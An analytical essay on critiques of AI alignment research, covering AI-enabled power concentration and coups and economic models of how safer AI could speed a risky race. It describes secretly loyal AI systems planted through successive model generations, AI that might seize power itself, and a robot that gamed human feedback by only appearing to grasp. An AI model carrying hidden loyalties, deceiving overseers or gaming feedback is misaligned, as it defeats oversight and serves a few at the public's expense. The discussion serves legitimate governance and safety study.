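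Power could become concentrated without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people's participation. Organisations that replace people with more competitive AI would displace those that don't, and could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. This argument supports the claim about refusal but ties it less closely to alignment research, because the pressure to replace people comes from AI doing their jobs better. Alignment adds to that pressure mainly by making AI reliable enough to employ.

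### A company that means well

In *Alignment is not enough*, an imaginary technology company called Onus announces an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any economically valuable computer work about as well as a human or better. Onus can guarantee, as far as anyone can, that the system will do what Onus intends.

Other people would immediately try to take the superintelligence. Rival companies and terrorist groups might attack the servers, and the US government could seize the system on national security grounds. If Onus fought them off, its leaders could in principle wait while the world worked out who should be in charge, but the essay argues that they probably would not.

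The chief executive might begin by asking for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases. The system finds them, but health services are slow to adopt them, so the chief executive has it plan how to win over officials, partly through minor threats. The plan works. Since inequality also makes people ill, the chief executive then turns to politics, first lobbying for influence and later helping a preferred candidate into office. When an international crisis breaks out, the chief executive settles it and sets up new global institutions.

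Onus's chief executive wants to help at every stage, so the example extends the bad principal problem beyond people who set out to misuse the system. It assumes that nobody stops the chief executive and that people who rose by pursuing narrow aims would not restrain themselves. An obedient AI could give moral advice, but nobody would have to follow it. In the essay's view, even a good result would be objectionable because the rest of humanity had no part in the decision.

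One reply is that Onus could publish its method, so that every developer could build an aligned system. Rivals would have strong reason to adopt a method that works at any level of capability. But if it works only up to some level, rivals who want a more capable product have a reason to go past that level, where the guarantee fails. Onus would also keep its computing power and its lead, and everyone who can afford a large AI project, including autocratic governments, would get the method. Publishing therefore addresses the fear of one dominant company better than the fear of a few obedient systems serving a few rulers.

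The essay instead suggests a council of states that could use the AGI only by unanimous consent, with each member holding part of a secret key. The council would probably approve cancer research but not military uses. The author thinks setting up the council would take far longer than the few months' lead Onus might have, so governments would have to start before anyone had built the AGI.

### Hidden loyalties and private access

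Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. In the simplest, an institution openly builds AI that obeys its leader. A company's managers might reject stricter ethical rules as bad for productivity and replace its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. The AI would carry out an unethical order if no law forbade it. Or an army under pressure from a rival might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority.

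A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution but secretly works for someone else. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation would pass it to the next until armies and ministries were using systems secretly loyal to the executive. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but Forethought says these deceptions were basic and easy to discover. It also says that planting a loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would currently be very difficult. This would become easier once AI did the engineering, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

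Hidden loyalties complicate the idea that alignment research helps only the powerful. A model secretly loyal to a company's chief executive is perfectly aligned from the executive's point of view, but its customers are using a model with a concealed goal, which is what interpretability researchers and auditors want to detect. Better detection would help the public only if people outside the company could use it.

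The third danger is that a few people have powerful AI that nobody else has. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion human-equivalent copies if AI comes to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. Their owner could have them design weapons in secret, hack into military robots or plan a conventional campaign for power.

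Forethought combines all three dangers in a fictional case. Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests find nothing because no other organisation has comparable AI. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

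These scenarios, which Forethought published in April 2025, require AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and two of the three dangers also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Forethought does not think its argument depends on successful alignment, because a leader could stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and the AI might later take power for itself. A commenter on the report's LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, thinks that anyone who attempted such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, since they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to check it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the same point about states. A country might win the race expecting to rule the others, then lose control of its superintelligence, which could end up ruling everyone.

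Supporters can reply that a misaligned superintelligence leaves no human in control, so abandoning alignment research would not protect anyone from tyranny if companies built superintelligence anyway. This is a good reply to critics who would stop only the research, but not to those who would stop superintelligence too. Another weakness is that leaders are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, and alignment research would remove that deterrent.

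### Could the system refuse?

A value-aligned system could refuse an order to help with a coup, as a conscientious soldier might. Forethought wants developers to write such refusals into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Under its proposed rules, models would follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Claude's constitution already forbids helping with a coup.

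It is difficult to write rules for when an AI should refuse an order that may be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what is legal, and an AI may not know enough to judge. A leader could also use another AI to draft a convincing justification for the order. An AI that refused every doubtful order would be much less useful, and commanders may not want to let a machine decide which orders to obey.

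Rulers may not want an AI that would refuse some of their orders. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it makes this point in a debate with Seth Herd, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few?*, citing the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government in any way. A ruler can also have the AI retrained to obey, which nobody can do to soldiers. Soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing orders, and an AI's constitution restores that check only while someone protects the training process from the people at the top.

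Forethought therefore recommends security that even senior executives cannot override, several independent suppliers of military AI, and limits on how much of it one person can command. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections but thinks others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, would be beyond any one person's power to remove.

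Someone would still have to choose the values. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, wants them chosen democratically because he thinks a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything. He put the chance of humanity reaching the future he has in mind at about 25 to 30 per cent. That future also requires international agreements on AI development, and hardware to verify compliance. A public process would make the choice more legitimate than a company's private decision, but it might not protect unpopular minorities.

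### Market power and command of the technology

The ability to direct a superintelligence is different from market power, which lets a company charge high prices or keep competitors out, and a company can have either without the other. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. That is reassuring about markets, but it would not limit what a modest-sized company could do with a system that planned better than every government. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects them to keep the most dangerous abilities private for longer, so a chief executive could face fierce competition for customers while controlling a system that nobody else had.

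Defenders of alignment research can also argue that computing power and capital concentrate control regardless of who solves alignment. Forethought gives several reasons why the number of leading AI projects may shrink. Training costs are rising quickly, and an industry with huge initial costs and low costs per extra customer tends towards monopoly. The first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead, then extend its lead by buying chips or lobbying for restrictions on rivals. Governments might also merge projects for security. All of these pressures would remain if alignment researchers stopped work.

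Capital requirements explain why there might be few projects, but not why a few people inside a project could act without the rest. They could do so only if obedient AI replaced the employees who might object or tell the press. Capital therefore accounts for much of the concentration of power between organisations, while alignment contributes more to concentration within them.

*New 80k problem profile* acknowledges that researchers disagree about the most likely route to concentrated power. Some worry most about a company head, others about a head of state, and others about economic forces that empower a few people who never sought power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. Most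 of this risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's government can see the danger and has the means to stop it.

These numbers are weak evidence because they combine gut estimates with a simple model. But the reasoning behind the 8 per cent is sound, and it changes who the objection should focus on. The most likely ruler may be a president or party leader who takes over a technology company or works with one, rather than the few companies critics often warn about.

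### Could success be worse than failure?

Ruthenis claims that some successes would be worse than annihilation. The argument depends on how much information about human preferences developers can put into an AI. Describing a hell would take about as much information as describing a perfect world, which is a great deal, because the two descriptions are nearly the same with the sign reversed. Developers with crude tools could build neither, and their AI would probably kill people quickly in pursuit of some unrelated goal. Only developers with good tools could create lasting, deliberate suffering.

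Many people would then misuse those tools, in Ruthenis's view. Some believers think unbelievers deserve eternal torment, and less than a century ago most progressive countries would have erased minorities they now protect. Ruthenis also distrusts governments and the voting public, and would give the decision to a small group of altruistic people with philosophical training, probably from the LessWrong community. Ruthenis admits that this sounds like a villain's plan. The plan also concentrates power as much as any outcome the essay warns against, and gives outsiders no way to check whether the group deserves their trust.

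Herd and cousin_it disagree mainly about the premise about human nature, and they still disagreed after a month of revising their statements to answer each other. Cousin_it argues from history that people suffer most under rulers they cannot hold to account. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so the difference lay in how much power he had over each. Leopold wanted Congolese labour, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need, but Native Americans were not protected by the fact that the early United States did not need their labour.

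Herd thinks competition for power corrupts people, but completely secure power would probably improve them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone's life better while giving up almost nothing. Anyone who wished others even slightly more good than harm would probably do so. Herd puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, largely because a truly sadistic person might get control, and he accepts that such people are more common among the powerful.

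No ruler has ever had the security that Herd describes, so his theory can't be tested directly against history. The nearest evidence is how rulers have treated people who posed no threat to them, and it mostly supports cousin_it. One commenter also doubts that comfort improves people, and compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and never has to grow up. Herd replied that his argument holds even if rulers don't improve, as long as they start with more goodwill than ill will.

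A rough calculation shows how much depends on these guesses. If Herd's 1 to 10 per cent applied to the small groups in nonplus's 23 per cent, the chance of a horrible outcome after successful alignment would be about 0.2 to 2.3 per cent. If unaligned superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and we ignore all the good an aligned one might do, leaving alignment unsolved would be better only if the horrible outcome were at least 43 times as bad as extinction. Ruthenis would reject these low probabilities, having put the risk of permanent dystopia above 90 per cent for a plan to first use a narrowly aligned AI to halt other AI research. At 90 per cent, the dystopia would need to be only slightly worse than extinction. The calculation also changes completely if governments can prevent superintelligence, because alignment would not be what saves people from extinction.

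### Would many AI systems be safer?

Another reply is to spread AI so widely that no principal can dominate. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that competing AI systems could check one another. Defenders of websites and infrastructure need good AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Naam would rather have several companies sell access to their models than just one, and he also wants models that anyone can download.

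Naam argues in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* that the burden of proof falls on those who want a single, carefully built superintelligence. His evidence on what concentrated power does is more than a century of history, while he says the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader objected that nobody would welcome a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Naam's economic argument is that language models lack the network effects that lock customers into an operating system, and that switching between them can stay cheap. This is a good argument about market power but less convincing about control of the technology, because customers cannot switch to a system that its owner never sells.

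*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that a few competing systems would differ greatly from billions. Cousin_it fears that if several rulers with AI competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would win. This is an argument against limiting control of AI to a handful of companies or states, and cousin_it would rather have many AIs owned by many people.

Herd thinks wide ownership would be worse once AI could invent new weapons or build better AI. He compares such a system to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. With enough owners, one would eventually use it. Preventing that would take surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power wide ownership was supposed to avoid. Cousin_it answers that defences improve too, so someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement. Another commenter calls this a bet that defence will beat attack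 for every threat technology ever puts within reach of a small group.

Biology is a hard case for cousin_it's argument because a virus can spread while people are still making and distributing a cure. A pandemic may not even require an attacker. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) describes a legitimate laboratory that uses AI to run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens and accidentally starts a pandemic. Cyberattacks fit the argument better because defenders can find and patch many weaknesses in advance.

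In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd thought people could survive with a handful of human-controlled superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely. He was unsure whether to keep helping with intent alignment until he understood where it would lead. A commenter on *Plurality and 6pack care* expects even a world of many moderately capable AIs to drift towards very capable systems that take power from people or manipulate them.

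The two camps agree more about present systems than about superintelligence. Herd says he would like power to be widely distributed until AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Naam says he would change his mind about plural AI if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. They disagree about how likely such a model is and who should have to prove it. Herd and cousin_it would both prefer a value-aligned superintelligence, or no superintelligence, to either arrangement they were debating.

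## Models of how safer AI could speed up a risky race

The racing objection applies no matter who would give a superintelligence its orders. Critics usually make it informally, but economists and other researchers have also built mathematical models of AI races. These models help to show when safer technology would make the world more dangerous, and in some of them it never does.

### The argument in words

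Nielsen describes a cycle in which alignment makes AI systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media, as RLHF did for ChatGPT, and their success draws capital and talent into the race. The next systems are more capable, so they need better alignment techniques to stay acceptable, and the cycle repeats. Nielsen thinks this looks like what society should want in the short term, because it rewards companies for well-behaved systems and makes a loss of control less likely. Meanwhile, dangerous abilities build up faster than institutions learn to contain them.

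Nielsen calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because it helps them sell AI. Markets don't reward people in the same way for stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, so that work stays small while alignment grows with the companies. He compares this to a swimmer with weak arms who concentrates on arm strength, which helps for a while and then starts to make the swimmer worse.

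Guest and colleagues describe two more ways aligned AI could speed up the development of its successors. A more useful system can help with the research that produces the next one. Alignment work can also remove legal obstacles. For instance, if a law requires companies to explain decisions made by AI, progress in interpretability would let them sell AI where they could not before.

*The case for stopping AI safety research* focuses more on the failures people get to see. It argues that present systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing these failures will leave only ones that people cannot understand or foresee. It also argues that safety researchers do developers "a huge economic service". If the researchers stopped, or kept their results secret, capabilities would advance somewhat more slowly and developers would have to face public opinion while the harms were still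 manageable.

One commenter on the post doubted that stopping would slow capabilities much, because developers who could not make a model reliable might try to get more value out of it by making it more capable. Another pointed out that safety research does not produce better chips or more efficient training, so it cannot speed up progress that comes from building larger models. Nielsen's cycle is a partial answer to this, since sales help pay for larger models.

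A third commenter proposed that research is worth doing if it brings forward working alignment by more time than it brings forward an AI that could take over. Suppose that without a certain project, researchers would solve alignment in 2040 and companies would build such an AI in 2035. If the project moves those dates to 2037 and 2034, the dangerous gap shrinks from five years to three, so by this test the project is worth doing even though it speeds up capabilities.

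### Why fuel is an imperfect comparison

Some critics compare safer AI to more efficient engines. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that engines that needed less coal would increase Britain's total coal use, because people would find so many more uses for them. If each unit of AI capability adds risk r and developers build K units, total risk is rK. If researchers halve r, total risk rises only if K more than doubles. For example, with r halved, total risk falls by a quarter if K grows from 100 to 150, but rises by a quarter if K grows from 100 to 250.

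The analogy is inexact in three ways. A factory owner pays for every tonne of coal, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it. Coal use also adds up without limit, but a catastrophe that ends the industry can happen only once, so rK approximates the probability of one only when rK is small. Finally, r is unlikely to stay constant as K grows, because more capable systems can do more damage.

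The Jevons effect fits one part of Nielsen's argument well. If alignment makes each dollar of computing yield more useful work, customers may buy so much more computing that total spending rises. Risk compensation better fits the part about danger. A developer who fears a catastrophe may hold back, and will hold back less once a catastrophe seems less likely. This can happen even if demand for AI doesn't grow.

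### A lab that chooses its own speed

A small model shows how risk compensation could do more than cancel out a safety improvement. Suppose an AI lab chooses a speed x, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−rx), where r is the risk per unit of speed. The lab values its situation at v if it stands still and at v + x if it goes at speed x and nothing goes wrong. It counts a catastrophe as zero. Its expected payoff is therefore

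(v + x)e^(−rx)

Going faster raises the value of success at a proportional rate of 1/(v + x) and lowers the chance of success at a proportional rate of r. The lab speeds up until the two rates are equal, which gives x = 1/r − v.

Suppose v is 1 and r is 0.5. The lab chooses a speed of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. Alignment researchers then halve r to 0.25. At the same speed, the chance would fall to 22 per cent. But the lab now prefers a speed of 3, so the chance rises from 39 to 53 per cent.

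This result depends on v being positive. At the lab's chosen speed, rx equals 1 − rv, so total risk then rises as r falls. A positive v means the lab prefers having no advanced AI to a catastrophe, as most people presumably do. When each step is very dangerous, the lab moves slowly to protect what it already has. Once the steps are safer, it accepts a higher total risk of losing that in return for a larger gain. If v were 0, the lab would always choose a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, however good safety technology became. If v were negative, because the lab thought life without advanced AI was worse than catastrophe, safety research would reduce the risk.

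The model also assumes that the lab can always go faster, but real labs run out of chips, money and engineers. The table shows what happens when v is 1 and the lab's top speed is 3.

| Risk per unit of speed (r) | Speed with no limit | Chance of catastrophe | Speed with a limit of 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
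| 0.10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 61% | 3 | 14% |

When there is a limit on how fast labs can go, safety research first raises the risk and then lowers it, because a lab already at the limit can't respond to better safety by speeding up. Air travel has followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough for mass travel, further improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

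A lab can raise the chance of catastrophe and still choose well by its own values. In the original example, its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 when r falls, so the extra speed is worth the extra danger to the lab. Other people may have more to lose. Suppose everyone else gains as much as the lab does from speed but values the present at 10 instead of 1. Their expected payoff falls from 6.7 to 6.1, so they would have preferred the lab not to speed up.

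### The dangerous valley

A similar conflict arises when a company decides whether to release a finished system. This conflict produces the dangerous valley, which Guest and colleagues explain by the harm done to people other than the developer.

Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from a successful release and lose $40 billion in a catastrophe, while society, including the company, would gain $20 billion from success and lose $1,980 billion in a catastrophe. Releasing benefits the company on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but benefits society on average only if it is below 1 per cent. The valley is the range between 1 and 20 per cent, where the company expects to gain from a release that leaves society worse off on average.

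At a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, the company keeps the system to itself and nobody is harmed. Alignment researchers then reduce the chance to 10 per cent. The company now expects to gain $5 billion from releasing the system, so it does, and the expected loss to society is $180 billion. If the researchers reduce the chance further, to 0.5 per cent, society has an expected gain of $10 billion. In this example, alignment research harms society unless it reduces the risk far enough.

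The width of the valley depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for. If a court could make it pay $990 billion after a catastrophe, the company would release the system only if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 per cent, and the valley would disappear. Such a penalty would be hard to enforce, because few companies could pay it and no court could collect it after human extinction.

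Guest and colleagues point out that regulators and the public, as well as developers, can lead society into the valley, because they may stop objecting once a system looks safe enough. A valley can also appear before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous even inside the company.

### Races that nobody can leave

Competition gives developers a reason to hurry that has little to do with how safe the technology is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of this pressure in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended it. In the model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds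 transformative AI first, and its s is the chance that the world avoids disaster.

The model also includes enmity, e, which represents how much the teams' aims differ. If e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, while at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

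For n teams, and for μ below e, the average risk is

disaster risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 0.3 face a 90 per cent risk. A higher μ means that safety measures set a team back less relative to the effect of capability, so better alignment methods would raise μ. Doubling it to 0.6 lowers the risk to 80 per cent, but the risk returns to 90 per cent if three more teams then join the race.

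Better safety technology cannot backfire in this model because some team always builds the AI. No team can decide that the AI is too dangerous and stop, so the model cannot test the critics' main worry, that better safety would make teams less cautious about building it. The model is a fair description of a race that nobody can leave, and it shows why a close race is dangerous. Some behavioural evidence points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

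Models of the trade-off between safety and performance can also let developers choose how to divide their resources between the two. Suppose a new tool doubles what each safety researcher can achieve. A company could keep its old level of safety with half as many safety researchers and move the rest to capabilities. It could also use the improvement to justify a more powerful system. Whether risk falls depends on how much of the improvement the company uses in these ways, and rivalry pushes it to use more.

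Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modeled races between hostile rivals in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), their model combines the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, where states weigh power against catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. Competitors in the model can also learn more by waiting to deploy the technology. In such a race, a safety improvement makes deploying today less dangerous, but it can also make waiting less worthwhile, so a state that fears its rival might deploy sooner.

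### Races where companies can slow down

Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh come closer to the critics' worry, because the firms in them can stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so the firms can safely keep earning money from it after they stop. A firm keeps going while the next step would raise its profits by a larger proportion than the risk it adds.

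The illustrative lab followed the same rule. Suppose a firm's profits are proportional to 1 + t, where t is its level of technology, and a rival's progress reduces those profits by the same proportion at every t. If the risk per step is 0.5, the firms stop at level 1, and the chance of disaster is 39 per cent. If the risk per step is 0.25, they stop at level 3, and the chance is 53 per cent. Safer technology can therefore make disaster more likely even without extra pressure from competition. The firms go further if a rival's progress makes each step more profitable, or if they learn too slowly that the rival has stopped. If they learn this very slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

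In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms can pause and restart while safety research advances in the background, raising a threshold at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it moves above the threshold, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk never falls as that firm moves further above it.

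The effect of safety research depends on what it improves. Take the simplest case, in which the yearly risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 5 per cent a year if both raced. The firms earn more by keeping to the threshold than by racing if the yearly risk is above

(1 − g) × 5 per cent

If the safety threshold advances at a fifth of the firms' top speed, this cut-off is 4 per cent. At a yearly risk of 5 per cent, both firms would do better to keep to the threshold, where they face no risk. If researchers then make systems above the threshold less dangerous, so that the yearly risk falls to 2 per cent, both firms would do better to race, and if they race forever, disaster is eventually certain. If researchers instead speed up the threshold's advance to four-fifths of the firms' top speed, the cut-off falls to 1 per cent, and keeping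 to the threshold is the better choice even at a yearly risk of 2 per cent.

Firms may still race when both would do better to slow down, because neither wants to fall behind. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which the firms slow down together. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when the risk is high, and either can happen in between. Racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

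The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so the results don't depend on good intentions. If the firms also cared about harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to slow down.

### How much of the gain would companies give back?

Gan (2026) quantifies the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs race through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

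Gan sets up the model so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance. The gap is so large because a racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and might lose the prize by waiting. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if that reduces the danger 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

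Gan then supposes that safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. If the labs did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they raise the share of their computing power that they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. When Gan makes safety research up to twice as productive, the labs' reaction cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

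Risk compensation is only partial here, unlike in the single-lab model, partly because extra research saves little time. By Gan's formula, going from 50 to 61 per cent ends the takeoff period only about a month sooner.

Making safety research less productive doesn't slow the labs down either. At three-quarters of the original productivity, they spend 95 per cent of their computing power on capability research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89 per cent. They learn less about safety from a month's delay, so they have less reason to wait. This counts against the proposal to stop safety research, because a slower pace is worthwhile partly for the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the meantime.

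Requiring every lab to do more safety work also helps less than it first appears. When Gan raises the share of computing power each lab in the model devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs take the extra power from serving customers and also increase the share for capability research to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

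These figures illustrate a scenario and are not predictions. The 75 per cent chance comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the labs' starting speed and then adjusted the strength of competition to match it. The model also leaves out Nielsen's cycle, since the labs' income from customers does not affect their choices and their computing power grows at the same rate whatever they sell. If better alignment brought in customers and investors who paid for more chips, the labs could offset more of the gain than Gan calculates.

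### When better safety technology lowers the risk

How much safety research speeds up the race depends largely on whether fear of a catastrophe is holding companies back. If they already build as fast as they can, making them less cautious will have little effect. Some evidence suggests that rivalry matters more than fear at present. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." If he meant it, his company was already going faster than he thought wise, and a safety breakthrough could not speed it up as much.

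Risk compensation could become more important if companies did agree to slow down, because they might relax the agreement after good news about safety. A fixed speed limit would prevent this. In the model of the single lab, a rule that kept the speed at 1 would preserve the full benefit of the safety improvement, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. Even a limit that the companies could revise might be enough to keep some of the benefit. When Gan makes safety research 25 per cent more productive under the common rule, the labs choose to go somewhat faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

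The effect of safety research also depends on which systems it makes safer. Research on a system that a company is about to release anyway reduces the risk directly, but research on a more powerful system that the company is holding back out of caution may persuade it to release that system too. This is a problem for superalignment research, which is about the most powerful systems. The best defence of it is that someone will build those systems even if they remain dangerous, in which case caution would not have prevented them. Another point in its favour is that companies need time to respond to better safety, and the risk is lower until they do.

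All of these models treat a catastrophe as equally bad whenever it happens. Another argument drops that assumption and holds that safety measures only lead to a worse failure later. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate it with a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. They do not apply this argument to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

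Whether failure is certain depends on how fast safety improves. If the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19 per cent. If the yearly chance stops falling at 1 per cent, a disaster is certain eventually. Cappelen and colleagues expect something like the second case, because safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and equipment, and because perfect safety takes much finer control than causing damage. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk can fall to zero, but weaker reasons to refuse safety measures, since a delay of several decades would be valuable in itself and would give people time to find better safety measures.

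### Real and apparent safety

Developers respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the true risk. In the single-lab model, suppose the true risk per unit of speed is still 0.5, but a new technique leads the lab to believe it is 0.25. The lab raises its speed from 1 to 3, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39 to 78 per cent. If the technique really does halve the risk per unit of speed, the same increase in speed raises the chance only to 53 per cent. If the improvement is real but the lab does not notice it, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

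Guest and colleagues describe how such mistakes can happen. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robot to grasp objects, but the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A technique can also work well on present systems and fail on later ones, so people's initially reasonable confidence in it becomes misplaced.

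Research that exposes problems has the opposite effect. If the overconfident lab learned the true risk, it would go back to a speed of 1, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 78 to 39 per cent even though the technology was no safer. Such research is even more useful when several labs disagree about the risk, because the most optimistic lab has the most reason to press ahead. Many alignment methods, such as interpretability and tests for deception, can be used in this way. Critics who object to training techniques that make models more pleasant to use therefore have much less reason to object to research that tests whether the models are safe.

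Public failures can also correct false confidence. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was obviously misaligned. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make the problem less blatant, and that it may have been good for the world that it failed to, because the episode made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. That benefit is a poor reason to leave faults in more capable systems, whose first public failure could do far more damage.

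## How people respond to lower risk in experiments and in other technologies

The race models differ widely on how much of a safety gain developers would offset by taking more risk, because each makes different assumptions about how people react to danger. Researchers have measured that reaction in a laboratory game about AI companies, on public roads, on racetracks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. People usually offset part of the gain or none of it, though motor racing comes closest to an exception.

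### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 340 people, recruited online, play a game in pairs. Each player ran a company racing the other's to develop a technology. In every round both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more at once:

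| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chose Safe | Payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was

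maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk, which only winners faced, was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Two players who always chose Safe would earn an average of 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 units each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. So players had a strong reason to be more careful when the maximum risk was high, but most hardly reacted. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group.

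Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players did not. This is a fairly direct test of risk compensation. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 51 per cent chance of a setback. Players in the 60 per cent group would have had to choose Unsafe in about 85 per cent of rounds to face the same chance. They chose it no more often than the 90 per cent group did, so their chance was about 33 per cent.

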